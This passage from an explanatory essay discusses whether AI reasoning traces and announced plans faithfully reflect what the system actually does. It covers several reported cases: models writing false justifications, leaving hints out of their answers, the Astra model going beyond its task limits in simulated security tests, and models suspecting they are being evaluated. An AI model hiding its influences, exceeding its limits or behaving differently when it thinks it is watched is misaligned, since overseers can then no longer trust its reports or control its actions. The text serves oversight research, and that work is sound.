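Hiding the trace does not reward honesty either. A model that writes a false justification for a correct answer scores as well as one that writes the real reason. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so habits it learns from having its answers graded, such as sounding sure, could spread to its reasoning.

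Some safety methods require grading the reasoning itself, for example to reward each sound step in a proof. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that this might turn out to be the right choice even if it makes reasoning traces harder to monitor. The designer of a household robot might reasonably accept a less revealing trace for fewer mistakes at the table, but can't then honestly present the graded self-talk as an unedited view of the robot's thinking.

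Readability and faithfulness therefore need separate scores. Davies and Bearman propose rating a trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), regardless of whether it is correct or faithful. The drone's remark about its battery would score 4.

### What a summary leaves out

A developer who shows users a summary can leave the trace unpolished, much as JANUS keeps its inner speech separate from its outer speech. But the summary can be no more faithful than the trace, and may be less. If a trace mentions an influence in 70% of cases, and the summary keeps half of those mentions (an invented figure), the user learns of the influence in only 35% of cases. The summarising model has to select what to include, and may drop a passing reference to the operator's opinion. It may also cut hesitation and abandoned plans, which could help a teammate predict where the system is likely to go wrong.

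In Young's experiment, models often mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of what they told the user. He searched for telltale words and found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 93% of traces and 0% of answers. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress what they know. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that he had asked them to select one option, and an answer of a line or two has little room to mention the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the answer misses the hint.

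Outside researchers can't make up for this unless they see the raw traces. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to them, and some developers have already shared theirs with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Access can come with conditions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

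### Comparing words with actions

A drone operator can't edit the drone's reasoning or read its raw trace, but she can write down what it says it will do and compare this with what it does.

Comparing what a system announces with what it does works best if the announcement is specific and comes before the action. If a system says "I'll search the footbridge, then fly to the ridge within ten minutes", its partner can check whether it does. "I am getting better", from the robot that learned a puzzle in Naples, can't be checked against any particular move. When self-talk is too vague, the partner can ask the system what it will do next and what would change its mind.

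A few successes prove little. If a fraction *m* of the drone's announcements are false, and they are independent of one another, the chance that *n* announcements in a row all come true is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If one announcement in ten is false, ten in a row will still come true 35% of the time. Thirty in a row will come true only about 4% of the time, so after thirty the operator has fair grounds to think that the drone is right more than nine times in ten. This applies only to the kind of flight she has observed, so thirty flights in calm weather give her little evidence about whether the drone's announcements will be true in a storm.

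When an AI departs from the plan it announced, people also need to interpret why. A drone that announced it would search the ridge but turned back when the wind rose may have reported its plan accurately and then changed it for a good reason. The change is a warning sign if the drone doesn't report it or gives a reason that doesn't fit the conditions.

Actions that match what an AI said also don't confirm its reasons. The drone might say that it is avoiding the ridge to save its battery, and then avoid the ridge, although the real cause is the map. The operator can test the stated reason by putting in a fresh battery or offering the truck. If the drone still won't go, the battery was not the only reason. This is in effect the hint test run from the outside, since she changes one thing and sees whether the behaviour changes too. Pepper's partner could likewise repeat a request in a neutral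 voice to find out whether the harsh voice was really what annoyed it.

This kind of check could have caught a mismatch that AISI found in Astra. The Financial Express reports that in simulated security tests, the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. Someone who read the trace might have wrongly assumed that Astra would respect those limits. It went beyond them much less often when the researchers spelled out that anything not listed was off limits.

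Checks made during ordinary work have an advantage over laboratory tests, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote, in 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one test, that they might be under evaluation. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the figure was 4.6 to 23.5%. These percentages include only suspicions that the models wrote down.

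There is some support for the claim that a model's explanations of itself help people predict its behaviour. Davies and Bearman cite an evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues whose title states this conclusion. Predictions of how a model will answer a related question are easier to score than predictions of what a robot will do in a kitchen, but the same method would work for both. A researcher could record each of Pepper's announcements, vary the conditions it mentions, and count how often Pepper's next movement matches the announcement.
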